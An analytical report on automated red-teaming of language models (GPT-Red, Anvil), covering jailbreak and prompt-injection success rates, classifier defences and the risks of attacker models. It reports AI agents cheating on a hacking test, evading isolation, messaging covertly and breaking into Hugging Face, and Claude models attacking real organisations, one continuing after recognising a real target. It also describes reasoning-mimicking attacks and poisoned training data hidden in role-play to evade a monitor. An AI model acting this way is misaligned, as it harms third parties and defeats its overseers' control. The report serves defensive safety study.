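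Chen and colleagues also got more unusual ideas from the agents by accepting only methods that a model rated as sufficiently novel. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas. This is some evidence that models can do more than recombine familiar ideas, though the novelty ratings again came from a model.

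Chen and colleagues still have people choose or build the tests, and their results suggest that this work matters a great deal. When agents improved a model on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise to other tests. The agents needed several different tests of the same fault to find a real fix, and they didn't design those tests themselves.

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, argues that designing such measures is often the hardest part of experimental safety research. It is harder to automate than running the experiments because there is no verifiable signal of progress. Red teaming has the same problem. A program can quickly check whether an attack on a vending machine worked, but not whether the vending machine was worth attacking. To make this kind of judgement easier to automate, Cotton-Barratt suggests collecting training data and building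 benchmarks for it. People would have to supply much of that data at first, including examples of dangers that earlier tests missed.

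## Do defences keep up with attacks made by models?

Defences have improved quickly against the attackers that developers test them with. It is less clear whether they would stop new attackers, because attacking models are improving too, and a defence that stops one attacker may fail against another.

### Attack success and the gap in ability

For *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, researchers in Tübingen and elsewhere tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. They first fine-tuned each attacker on about 1,500 harmful examples so that it would stop refusing. The attackers then tried to get answers to 50 harmful requests using four published methods, with up to 25 attempts per request. As a measure of general ability, the researchers used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. The typical relation they found was

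logit(ASR) = 1.73 × [logit(a) − logit(t)] − 0.79.

Here a and t are the attacker's and target's scores, expressed as fractions between 0 and 1, and logit(p) means ln(p / (1 − p)). ASR is the share of requests on which at least one attempt worked, measured with the method that did best for that attacker and target.

According to the formula, a model that scores 80% and stays unchanged after release will get easier to break as better attackers appear.

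| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 80% | 9% |
| 80% | 80% | 31% |
| 90% | 80% | 65% |

When the two scores are equal, the logits cancel out and the predicted success rate is always 31%. In self-red-teaming, the attacker is a copy of the target and has about the same score, so a developer that builds each attacker from its newest model should keep finding weaknesses. One that keeps using the same attacker should find fewer with each release. The researchers forecast the same decline for people. They give a human red teamer a score of 89.8%, and by their formula that person would succeed on 31% of requests against an equally able model, 11% against one that scores 95% and 0.7% against one that scores 99%.

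The forecast for human attackers is uncertain. A test score may be a poor measure of a person's skill at jailbreaking, and logits exaggerate small differences near the top of the scale. Going from 98% to 99% counts about as much as going from 62% to 77%. The constant 31% is also only a rough guide, because when Kritz and colleagues had models attack copies of themselves, the success rate rose over 12 months of releases.

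Safety training can also move a model far from the curve. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted, though some were also known for refusing harmless requests. Training a model to attack can make it a better attacker than its test score suggests. GPT-Red, for example, attacks better than GPT-5.5, the model it started from.

Davies (2025), of the British government's AI Security Institute, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that a model's ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). The Tübingen researchers could explain 83% of the variation in their targets' resistance, after excluding the four Llama models. The difference probably comes from the systems sampled. Most of the Tübingen targets were open models that relied on their own training to refuse, while Davies was describing frontier systems,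 and some of their developers had put far more work into safeguards than others. The time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, which Davies attributes to engineering effort, though testers still broke every system.

Models fairly reliably become better attackers as their ability increases. Anvil, for example, succeeded more often when Anthropic ran it on stronger versions of Claude. But greater ability doesn't protect a model unless its developer also works on the defences. More computing power may also favour attackers. In a 2025 study cited in the Tübingen paper, Howe and colleagues concluded that attackers gain more from it than defenders gain from spending it on training against attacks.

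### What GPT-5.6 gained from GPT-Red

OpenAI included attacks from GPT-Red in GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning, then tested the model in several ways. The table gives the share of prompt injections that GPT-5.6 resisted, according to Wallace and colleagues.

| Attacks | Share resisted |
|---|---|
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the public competition's scenarios | more than 96% |
| Saved attacks that imitate the target's own reasoning | 95.9% |
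| Saved attacks by human competitors | 100% |
| Strong attacks and settings that OpenAI kept out of training | just over 50% to 89% |

GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of the attacks that imitate reasoning. Wallace and colleagues chose it for comparison because it had substantial training against prompt injection but none on attacks from a strong automated attacker. However, GPT-5.6 is several releases newer and differs in many other ways. OpenAI hasn't published results for a GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks, so it's hard to know how much of the gain came from training on those attacks. In the company's smaller experiments, targets trained by self-play became more robust than targets trained against a fixed attacker, which suggests that the training caused some of the gain.

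The last row shows the best test of whether GPT-5.6 learned something general. OpenAI ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held back from training one dataset from each area, such as web search, and everything involving agentic coding, where a model works on software using files and tools. These attacks had worked before, so stopping 50% to 89% of them is real progress, but between 11% and nearly half still succeeded.

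Grading errors make some of these scores slightly too low, since they can prevent any model from reaching 100%. The GPT-Red test also left out the protections that OpenAI adds around the model in its products, so an outsider should find the products harder to attack.

Wallace and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.6 refuses too much but don't report a figure. This omission is important because an assistant that ignored every instruction it found in an email would get a perfect score in the table, but would be useless to somebody who wanted it to follow the directions in a colleague's message. There is reason to expect few needless refusals, since GPT-Red's training rewards a target only if it finishes the user's task, but confirming this would require a measurement.

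### What Anthropic's classifiers gained from Anvil

Anthropic used Anvil to compare versions of the classifiers that stop Claude from revealing its private reasoning. It built a library of 79 test sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. 智东西 reports that the library cut evaluation time from about a day to three hours and still produced the same ranking of the defences. Anthropic then counted how many requests Anvil needed to get a substantial leak in half the sessions.

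| Model | Early classifier | Current classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |

The newer classifiers made Anvil send about three times as many requests. That would discourage a person typing by hand, but a program that sends one request a second could send 9,003 in two and a half hours. The library may also make an update look better than it is, because it starts Anvil on old strategies, and an update that blocks those could fail to block a new one.

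Anthropic also replayed a fixed set of attacks, and the share that the classifiers missed fell by almost 99%, from 31.5% to 0.4%. If each of Anvil's requests has the same independent chance of success, needing three times as many requests means that chance fell by about two-thirds. A developer that tested only with replayed attacks would therefore greatly overestimate its progress against an attacker that adapts.

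The defences also improved in real use. In requests to Anthropic's API, the success rate for extracting hidden reasoning fell from 18.6% to 8.1% for Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero for Fable 5.1. Anthropic cautions that it made several other improvements in the same period, so these drops can't be attributed to Anvil alone.

The zero success rate is more reassuring if many people tried. If none of 30 independent attempts worked, the true rate could still be nearly 10%, whereas with 3,000 failed attempts it would almost certainly be below about 0.1%. Real users may also stop trying long before Anvil stops, so their success rate can reach zero on a model that Anvil still breaks.

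Classifiers also slowed Anvil down in the cybersecurity tests, but it still completed nearly all the tasks. Most tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages with the target's safeguards off and 1,000 to 10,000 with them on. The largest increase was 28-fold.

### What the defences cost

A classifier can stop more attacks just by blocking more requests, so its security gains must be weighed against the harmless requests it blocks. The best public figures come from Anthropic. Its first Constitutional Classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation required by 23.7%.

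Two kinds of attack still got past them. One split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and had the model put it back together. The other got the model to disguise its answer, for example by using innocent names for chemicals. A filter that sees only the answer can miss the disguise, so Anthropic built one that reads the question and answer together. This cut successful attacks by more than half but needed 50% more computing power.

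Anthropic then developed a defence that needs less computation. A small probe screens every conversation by reading the model's internal activity as it writes, and only suspicious exchanges go to classifiers that need more computation. In a month of real traffic, this system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, and it adds only about 1% to the computation required. Both figures are lower than for the earlier defence, so better security doesn't always require more refusals or more computation.

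Defences may affect more harmless requests when they protect the most capable models. When Fable 5 gets a request in a sensitive area such as biology or cybersecurity, the weaker Opus 4.8 can answer instead. According to SecurityWeek, this happened in up to 5% of sessions in early use, a much larger share than 0.05%. However, some of those sessions were presumably dangerous, and the affected users got an answer from the weaker model instead of a refusal.

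### Tests by outsiders

OpenAI and Anthropic produced most of these results themselves. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of four companies' models. FAR.AI assembled jailbreaks from 67 building blocks, most adapted from public sources. It tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 put together by experts, using requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of these five areas.

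| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The very large differences between companies support Davies's view that effort matters more than ability. Timm and colleagues argue that the weaker developers could have prevented these failures with publicly described methods that their competitors already use.

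However, finding no working attacks doesn't prove that Fable 5 is safe. If one combination in a thousand worked on it, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss all of them 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so at that rate more than 100,000 would work. The experts' failure makes such a rate less likely. But Timm and colleagues also deliberately left out attacks that query the target and adapt to its replies, as Anvil and GPT-Red do, and they say that passing their test doesn't guarantee security.

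The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence did use adaptive attacks, which it ran with HackAgent, its automated red-teaming toolkit. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* gives these success rates against three Anthropic models, listed from oldest to newest.

| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search that adapts to the target's replies | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
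| A single persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Both of the above, pooled | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Fixed disguises, such as codes and role-play | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

Fixed disguises almost never worked, which fits FAR.AI's results of zero and Anthropic's replay test. The attacks that worked were mostly adaptive, and they usually succeeded within one or two revisions.

Fable 5 was clearly harder to break than Opus 4.8 when the same model attacked both, partly because Fable 5 answered less often. It responded to 56% of the messages in the adaptive search, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. When they responded, the two models gave harmful answers at nearly the same rate, 9.7% and 10.1%. Not answering is a good defence against a harmful request, but every request in the study was harmful, so the results can't show how many harmless requests Fable 5 would also have left unanswered.

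Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, did worst. Anthropic's update may have made the model easier to persuade, but the institute had also switched its attacker from Qwen3-32B to the newer Qwen3.8-27B. By the Tübingen formula, a more capable attacker would succeed more often even against an equally robust target. Separating the two explanations would require testing the newer attacker on Fable 5.

FAR.AI's results for Grok also suggest that an update can fix one weakness without fixing others. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, they found about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more.

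### Resistance to the next attacker

A low success rate can become outdated when somebody builds a better attacker. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that its automated attacker succeeded on 5.4% of cybersecurity tests against the new model and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. The attacker had 400 turns and could rewind the conversation whenever the safeguards blocked it, according to the security news site SC Media. Outsiders had made about 100,000 attempts in a bug bounty and found no universal jailbreak.

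Five months later, Anvil completed 95% of Anthropic's cybersecurity tasks, compared with 60% for the best earlier attacker. These weren't the tests from June, so we can't tell how Fable 5 would have done, but the results show that a better attacker can raise a mediocre success rate to a nearly perfect one.

GPT-5.6's best results have a similar weakness, because GPT-5.6 trained on GPT-Red's attacks but GPT-Red never trained against GPT-5.6. The fairest test would use a successor to GPT-Red that had trained against GPT-5.6. The rate might stay below 4%, or it might jump, as happened when Diao and colleagues tried their last attacker on a target that resisted nearly all of the first one's prompts.

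The next attacker may also use a completely different method. UK AISI's automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers required no information beyond whether the filter had blocked each input, and it also got past one of OpenAI's input classifiers.

### Why one gap can be enough

An attacker can choose the method that works best, while a defender has to stop all of them. Suppose there are 50 kinds of attack, and a developer has a 98% chance of fixing each one completely. If the fixes are independent, the chance that it has fixed all 50 is

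0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%.

The system would resist 98% of the kinds of attack on average, but there would still be a 64% chance that at least one worked. An average over many attacks is therefore a poor guide to what a patient attacker can do. If the attack that works is a universal jailbreak, the attacker can also reuse it and share it with others.

Attackers can also choose between companies. If Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro can do the job, it hardly matters to a criminal that Fable 5 refuses. FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), has the subtitle "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". This is only partly true, because a model that is easy to break may be less capable, and an attacker who needs the strongest model's help can't simply switch.

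Defenders can make the attacker's job harder by combining safeguards, but several filters help only if they don't all make the same mistakes. Anthropic found that its internal probe catches some attacks that its external classifier misses, and vice versa.

A developer can also watch for attempted attacks. Anvil needs thousands of requests, and each one could reveal the attacker. If every conversation had an independent 2% chance of getting the attacker banned, the chance of avoiding a ban for 100 conversations would be only 13%. Attackers can open more accounts, but this takes effort and can leave more traces.

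This kind of monitoring may improve as models do. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after it responds. With Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Zhang and colleagues report that the assessments improve with the model, and that the system has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

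The 78% figure measures agreement with another classifier, which could miss the same attacks. A message that fools Claude into answering might also fool it into reporting the conversation as harmless. A false positive rate of 1% also produces many false alarms. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, then in a million conversations the system would flag 78 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Claude also gives each conversation a priority score, presumably so that reviewers can start with the worst.

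### Does self-attack make models steadily safer?

Wallace and colleagues call their method a "flywheel" for safety, in which a strong attacker helps make the next model harder to break, and that model is then used to train a stronger attacker. Earlier versions of GPT-Red have supplied attacks for every OpenAI production model since GPT-5.2. When OpenAI ran the final GPT-Red against its models from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6, it succeeded less often against the newer ones.

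The falling rates are good evidence that OpenAI's models are getting better at resisting GPT-Red. But all the rates come from tests with the same attacker, which is closely related to the ones whose attacks the models trained on. The rates would fall in the same way if the models had learned to resist one family of attacks and were no harder for anyone else to break. The human attacks that failed against GPT-5.6 are some evidence of broader progress, though the people who wrote them had no chance to adapt them to that model.

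The results also cover only prompt injections. Wallace and colleagues don't report whether GPT-Red's attacks made GPT-5.6 harder to jailbreak. Jailbreaks may be more difficult to defend against, since the model has to judge how dangerous a request is, and not just who made it.

A cycle like this could still be very useful, even if it never produces a model that nobody can break. It replaces cheap attacks with expensive ones, and it lets a developer find many weaknesses before release. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and has worked on this kind of robustness for a decade, was pessimistic until recently about defences against misuse, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

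Developers are starting to automate repairs. Chen and colleagues built agents to fix faults such as compliance with jailbreaks. For each method they tried, the agents trained the target model for only about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Those models were small, and repairing a frontier model takes much longer. But if finding a weakness takes hours and fixing it takes months, faster repairs may help more than a better attacker would.

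Speed matters because other people's attackers are also improving. The Italian institute ran its attacks with uncensored open-weight models on its own graphics processors, so a developer can't hold back such attackers by keeping its own attackers private. A model that stays in use without updates will face stronger attackers every few months. The Tübingen researchers therefore recommend that developers retest released systems whenever a much stronger open model comes out.

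## What harm could a model built to attack do?

A developer needs a strong attacker model of its own to find weaknesses before outsiders do, but that model could cause harm in four ways. Somebody could steal it or the attacks it has found. Outsiders could build their own version. The model could reach real systems that nobody meant it to touch. Training a model to attack could also make it behave worse in general. The evidence for these dangers is uneven. Models have already broken into real systems during safety testing, though not while red-teaming themselves. The idea that attack training makes a model behave worse in general is mostly conjecture.

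### Stealing the attacker or its attacks

GPT-Red's weights would probably be the most valuable thing to steal, because a thief would get the result of a very expensive training run without paying for it. The later part of that run seems to matter most. Wallace and colleagues report that simple attacks appeared early in training, while stronger and more complex ones, such as text that imitates the target's own reasoning, appeared only later. The weights would also stay useful after developers had blocked GPT-Red's old attacks, because the model can write new ones for models and products it has never seen.

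Someone who stole GPT-Red's weights would still need data-centre hardware, software for querying the target and an account that the target's owner hasn't shut down. Anyone able to copy those weights could probably also copy OpenAI's other unreleased models. Some of those may be more dangerous, so GPT-Red adds less to the total risk than its purpose suggests.

A file of successful attacks would be easier to steal and use than the model that generated them, but it would do much less damage if the attacks worked only on the models they were written for. Many of GPT-Red's attacks are specialised in this way, and attacks that an early version tailored to one target often failed on others.

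The attacks carry over better to older models. OpenAI saved some of the attacks from GPT-Red's training run and replayed them on other GPT versions, up to GPT-5.2. They worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models. A stolen file of attacks would therefore do the most harm to businesses that still run an old model.

The attacks that imitate a model's reasoning are the main exception, since they work on a wide range of models. A language model reads its instructions, its own reasoning and the web pages it opens as one long text. An attack that blurs the boundaries between these parts could work on any model that doesn't keep track of those boundaries well.

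Even these attacks mostly stop working once a developer trains against them. Only 4.1% of OpenAI's saved attacks of this kind still worked on GPT-5.6. If each attack had an independent 4.1% chance of working, a thief with ten of them would have about a 34% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.959¹⁰ ≈ 0.34). The real chance is probably lower, since a model that has learned to resist one attack will usually resist close copies of it.

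Keeping this kind of attack secret offers limited protection, because three outside researchers discovered it independently. OpenAI's paper prints eight randomly chosen GPT-Red attacks and shows GPT-5.6 resisting them. The company apparently didn't consider old attacks very dangerous once its newest model could resist them.

Anthropic's collection may be more sensitive because it includes universal jailbreaks, which 智东西 notes are easier to use at scale. A universal jailbreak is most dangerous between the day Anvil finds it and the day Anthropic fixes the weakness. A developer can reduce the danger by fixing the weakness quickly and letting few people see the jailbreak until then.

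Intruders may not need to copy a model's weights if they can use the model directly. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a limited test release of Claude Mythos, a model it considered capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks. A small group from a private online forum gained access the same day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group reportedly kept using the model, though not for hacking. The case suggests that access controls on a dangerous model can fail quickly. It is weaker evidence about GPT-Red, because OpenAI keeps that model for internal use, and it doesn't show that intruders can steal a model's weights.

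### Outsiders who build their own

Someone could try to build an attacker like Anvil on the public version of Claude, but Claude's safeguards would make that difficult. When Anthropic turned those safeguards on for Anvil's own attacking model, they blocked 97% of its sessions, 85% at the first message.

The other 3% could still be useful to an attacker who runs many sessions. Anvil ran about 649 sessions in the test on hidden reasoning, and 3% of those is about 19. But a session that gets past the safeguards may still yield nothing, and each of the 630 or so blocked sessions would give Anthropic a chance to notice the attacker and close the account. An outsider might also do better than 3% by disguising the task. In 2025, Kritz and colleagues used a single carefully written conversation to get an earlier Claude model to attack other models.

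None of this restricts somebody who uses an open-weight model. Anthropic can block a session because every message passes through its servers, where its classifiers can check it. A person who downloads a model runs it on their own machine, with no classifier unless they install one and no account for a company to close. The model may still have learned to refuse, but its user can alter the weights to suppress refusals, for example with an edit called abliteration. Skye and Eam used a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B that somebody had already abliterated and posted online.

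The researchers gave GPT 6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, 12 hours and one graphics processor to teach the altered Gemma to behave safely again. They left out biological and medical questions to avoid triggering safeguards on closed models. Those safeguards therefore limited the repair work, but wouldn't have limited anyone who used the altered Gemma as an attacker.

The other parts of an attacker are also easy to get. Franco (2026) ran the Italian institute's tests of Anthropic's models with HackAgent, the institute's open-source toolkit. It connects an attacker to a target, applies a chosen jailbreak method, scores the replies and logs every attempt. A good attacker doesn't have to come from a leading American laboratory either. In *Claudini*, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 developed attack algorithms about as well as Claude did.

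An outsider doesn't necessarily need inside access either. UK AISI's automated attack used only whether Anthropic's filter had blocked each input, yet it beat a system that human red-teamers had fully broken only once in more than 3,700 hours. Most criminals couldn't match UK AISI's specialists, but a method takes much less skill to run once somebody has turned it into a program. OpenAI is keeping GPT-Red to itself, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, but this can only slow outsiders down.

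How much harm an attacker could add with such a model depends on what the attacker wants. A criminal who needs help with malicious software may get it directly from an uncensored open-weight model. Using that model to jailbreak Claude makes sense only if Claude can do something the open model can't, so the extra danger comes from Claude's greater ability.

The gap matters much less for prompt injection, where the criminal wants access to something the victim's assistant can reach, such as a mailbox or a company's payment system. The criminal's own model can't provide that access, however capable it is. This is a reason to worry more about homemade versions of GPT-Red, which specialises in prompt injection, than about homemade versions of Anvil.

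### Attackers that reach real systems

In a planned test, GPT-Red attacked a live system, the vending machine in OpenAI's office. The stakes were low because the goals were only to get cheap goods and cancel one order. But the result shows that an attack developed in a simulation can work on the real system, even when the attacker has only a description of it.

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that, during cybersecurity evaluations, models had reached real outside systems without anyone's approval. These evaluations differed from self-red-teaming because the models had to break into test software rather than get past a related model's safeguards. The companies don't name GPT-Red or Anvil among the models responsible. The incidents are still relevant because the models ran without the usual cyber safeguards, as attacker models usually must.

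OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to leave each other messages, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

The agents were trying to cheat on their test, a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Most of the agents got the right answer by cheating. But they had read online that the grader would also check how they got it, which OpenAI's version did not do, so many kept attacking Hugging Face for days afterward.

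OpenAI had several chances to stop this. One of its teams noticed the messages and some of the unauthorised internet access in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's reasoning, but hadn't applied them to these evaluations. It estimates its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

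*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations, mostly in the belief that these were part of the exercise. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but Anthropic and its evaluation partner had misunderstood each other and left the connection open, so the models didn't have to break out of the test environment.

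The models reacted differently to signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 correctly concluded that it had reached a real company, but continued. Mythos 5 reasoned correctly that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. It published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. A newer research model stopped when it determined that its target was unrelated to the exercise. Anthropic cautions that three incidents in different tests are too few to show that newer models behave better.

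Anthropic later found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no other case as serious.

Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By 31 August it blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The later view seems more convincing, because an open connection explains how Opus 4.7 reached a real company but not why it continued after recognising what it had found.

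### What the incidents mean for running an attacker

Anthropic believes the safeguards on its public models would have blocked its models' break-ins. A red team can't rely on such safeguards, because they also stop most of an attacker's legitimate work, as they did with Anvil. If a developer has to turn them off for the attacker to work at all, the environment has to do more to contain it.

An attacker model without refusal training might also be less likely to stop itself, though neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a test of this. The Claude models in Anthropic's first three incidents still had their safety training, which may be why one of them stopped. OpenAI used a helpful-only model, which has no refusal training, as the attacker in some of its smaller self-play experiments.

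Better defences could make the problem worse, because OpenAI's agents took the greatest risks on tasks they couldn't solve, and an attacker model will face more of those as its targets improve. Once it has tried every permitted attack on GPT-5.6, it may look for a way to change the score or get into the computer that runs the test. OpenAI now rewards its models for recognising a broken or impossible task and stopping. An attacker model also needs to be rewarded for stopping and reporting that it found nothing.

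The expected number of attacks also grows with the number of runs. Anthropic's first three incidents came from six of the 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, or about one run in 23,500. At that rate, a developer with 100,000 similar runs would expect about four in which its model attacked a real system. The real number could be much higher or lower, because one faulty setup tends to cause several failures at once. For example, four of Anthropic's six runs involved the same organisation.

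However, most self-red-teaming is easier to contain than a hacking test. An attacker that only writes messages needs no connection except to its target, so a developer can cut it off from the internet completely. GPT-Red is harder to confine because it can write and run programs in a terminal. Its training gives no reward for an attack that breaks the rules of the exercise, but withholding the reward doesn't undo what the attacker has already done through the terminal.

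In Anvil's cybersecurity tests, the developer has to contain the target model as well as the attacker, because the target must carry out a complete attack. A mistake in the test network could expose outsiders to either model.

Many of the remedies are fairly ordinary. Anthropic's list includes checking every route to the internet before a test, watching the logs while it runs and stating clearly which systems are in scope. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal system prompt and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI's staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

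### Does learning to attack spoil a model's character?

GPT-Red is trained to deceive and manipulate other models, and it could carry this behavior into other work. There is good evidence that the effects of narrow training can spread in this way. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites several 2025 studies of emergent misalignment, in which researchers trained a model on a narrow set of examples, such as insecure code, and it became misaligned much more broadly. Another 2025 study produced a similar result with data that looked harmless, including biographical facts that were individually innocuous.

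Balcells Obeso and colleagues then tested whether a model could find such data deliberately. They had Claude write training examples that would make a small research model misaligned but get past a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses on its own training data. Claude could practise against the monitor and succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

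Jailbreaks also use fiction and role-play, so a developer that screens an attacker's training data for signs of danger might miss what the attacker would learn from it. This is an inference, because Claude was searching for data that would corrupt a model, and transcripts from an ordinary attacker might not corrupt one.

In one training run that contributed to the research model in OpenAI's incident, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and reinforcement learning rewarded this. OpenAI believes the rewards "may have contributed" to the model's later behaviour. That is plausible, but without a similar model that never received them, it's hard to tell how much difference they made.

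An attacker model also earns rewards for getting around restrictions, but with its operator's permission. GPT-Red might learn to deceive whenever deception works, or only when its operator asks for an attack. Its attack training rewards both behaviors equally, because the operator always wants an attack during that training.

The ordinary tasks that OpenAI mixed into the run included honesty and instruction-following, so they could help GPT-Red learn the second lesson. Wallace and colleagues describe these tasks as a way to keep GPT-Red strong in those areas, not as a treatment for misalignment. Their red-teaming evaluations measure how well GPT-Red attacks, so they can't show whether the attack training caused wider damage or whether the extra tasks prevented it. Emergent misalignment is well established for some kinds of narrow training, but the idea that it occurs in self-red-teaming attackers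 is still conjecture.

If it does occur, the harm would depend on how the developer uses the attacker. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red from the public and trained GPT-5.6 to resist its attacks. In Self-RedTeam and Safety Self-Play, the model that learns to attack is also the finished product, so any bad habits would affect its users directly. The model's training as a target might cancel these habits out, but that is also conjecture. Anvil should be less exposed because it relies mainly on Claude's general ability.

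### The cost of not looking

A developer could avoid some of these dangers by not building an attacker, but its models would keep their weaknesses. A simple calculation shows when searching for them is the safer choice. Take one weakness that the developer's attacker would find. Let p be the chance that outsiders find it by themselves, q the chance that the developer's file of attacks leaks, and f the chance that the developer fixes the weakness before either happens. If the developer doesn't search, outsiders get a working attack with probability p. If it does, and the three events are independent, the probability is

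(1 − f)(p + q − pq).

Suppose there is a 5% chance of a leak. If outsiders have a 30% chance of finding a weakness themselves, searching for it reduces the risk as long as the developer has more than about a 10% chance of fixing it in time. If outsiders have only a 1% chance of finding it, the developer needs more than an 83% chance of fixing it in time. Searching for obscure weaknesses that nobody knows how to fix could therefore do more harm than good.

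These numbers are invented, but the evidence suggests that most weaknesses are closer to the first case. Outsiders independently found GPT-Red's best-known attack, and open-weight models are making it easier to search for weaknesses. Developers can also fix much of what they find. GPT-5.6, for example, resists GPT-Red's saved attacks. Fixes work less well against an attacker that adapts, but a developer that doesn't search for weaknesses can't fix them.

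The calculation leaves out escapes, which can harm people outside the test. Hugging Face wasn't OpenAI's target, and the owners of the 15 systems that ran Claude's package had never agreed to take part in an evaluation. Preventing a repeat also takes time. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards.

That drawback is a good reason to treat different attackers differently. If an attacker only exchanges text with its target inside a closed network, running it poses little danger to anyone but the developer, who has much to lose by waiting. If an attacker runs code or gets its target to carry out real exploits, the developer should wait to run it until people have tried and failed to break out of its test environment.

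## Who may use such an attacker, and who should see what it finds?

OpenAI does not release GPT-Red. Its announcement says the company deliberately trained malicious skills into the model. Keeping GPT-Red separate from OpenAI's products keeps those skills away from adversaries, while GPT-5.6 still benefits from training on its attacks. OpenAI did publish the training loop, the rewards and some sample attacks, so outsiders who can afford the computing power could follow the same method.

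Academic researchers usually go further and publish attacks that other people can run. The Italian institute's HackAgent is open source, and the GPT-Red paper cites more than a dozen published attack methods. Publishing lets others check the results and build defences against the attacks. It also exposes weak defences, such as the 12 that Nasr and colleagues broke.

That argument is weaker for GPT-Red. Developers can train their models to resist a single published algorithm, but GPT-Red can keep writing new attacks. OpenAI also couldn't take the weights back once people had downloaded them.

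### Access for people the developer has checked

A developer can also let selected outsiders use a dangerous model without giving them the weights. OpenAI already does this for models with hacking skills. It launched a programme for security professionals in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026) and in April began expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

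OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes several tiers of access. People who verify their identity get existing models that refuse fewer security tasks. Those who also prove they work in cyberdefence can request GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled software without its source code. OpenAI may restrict customers whose activity it can't see, such as those whose data it doesn't retain.

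Anthropic made a similar distinction in June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small group of trusted partners in its Project Glasswing.

Both programmes are for defending software, and extending them to models that find jailbreaks would raise a new problem with permission. A security tester can show a contract from the owner of the network under test. A startup that builds an assistant on GPT-5.6 owns the assistant but not the model, so it can give permission only for attacks on its own assistant, though those attacks may also work on many others built on the same model.

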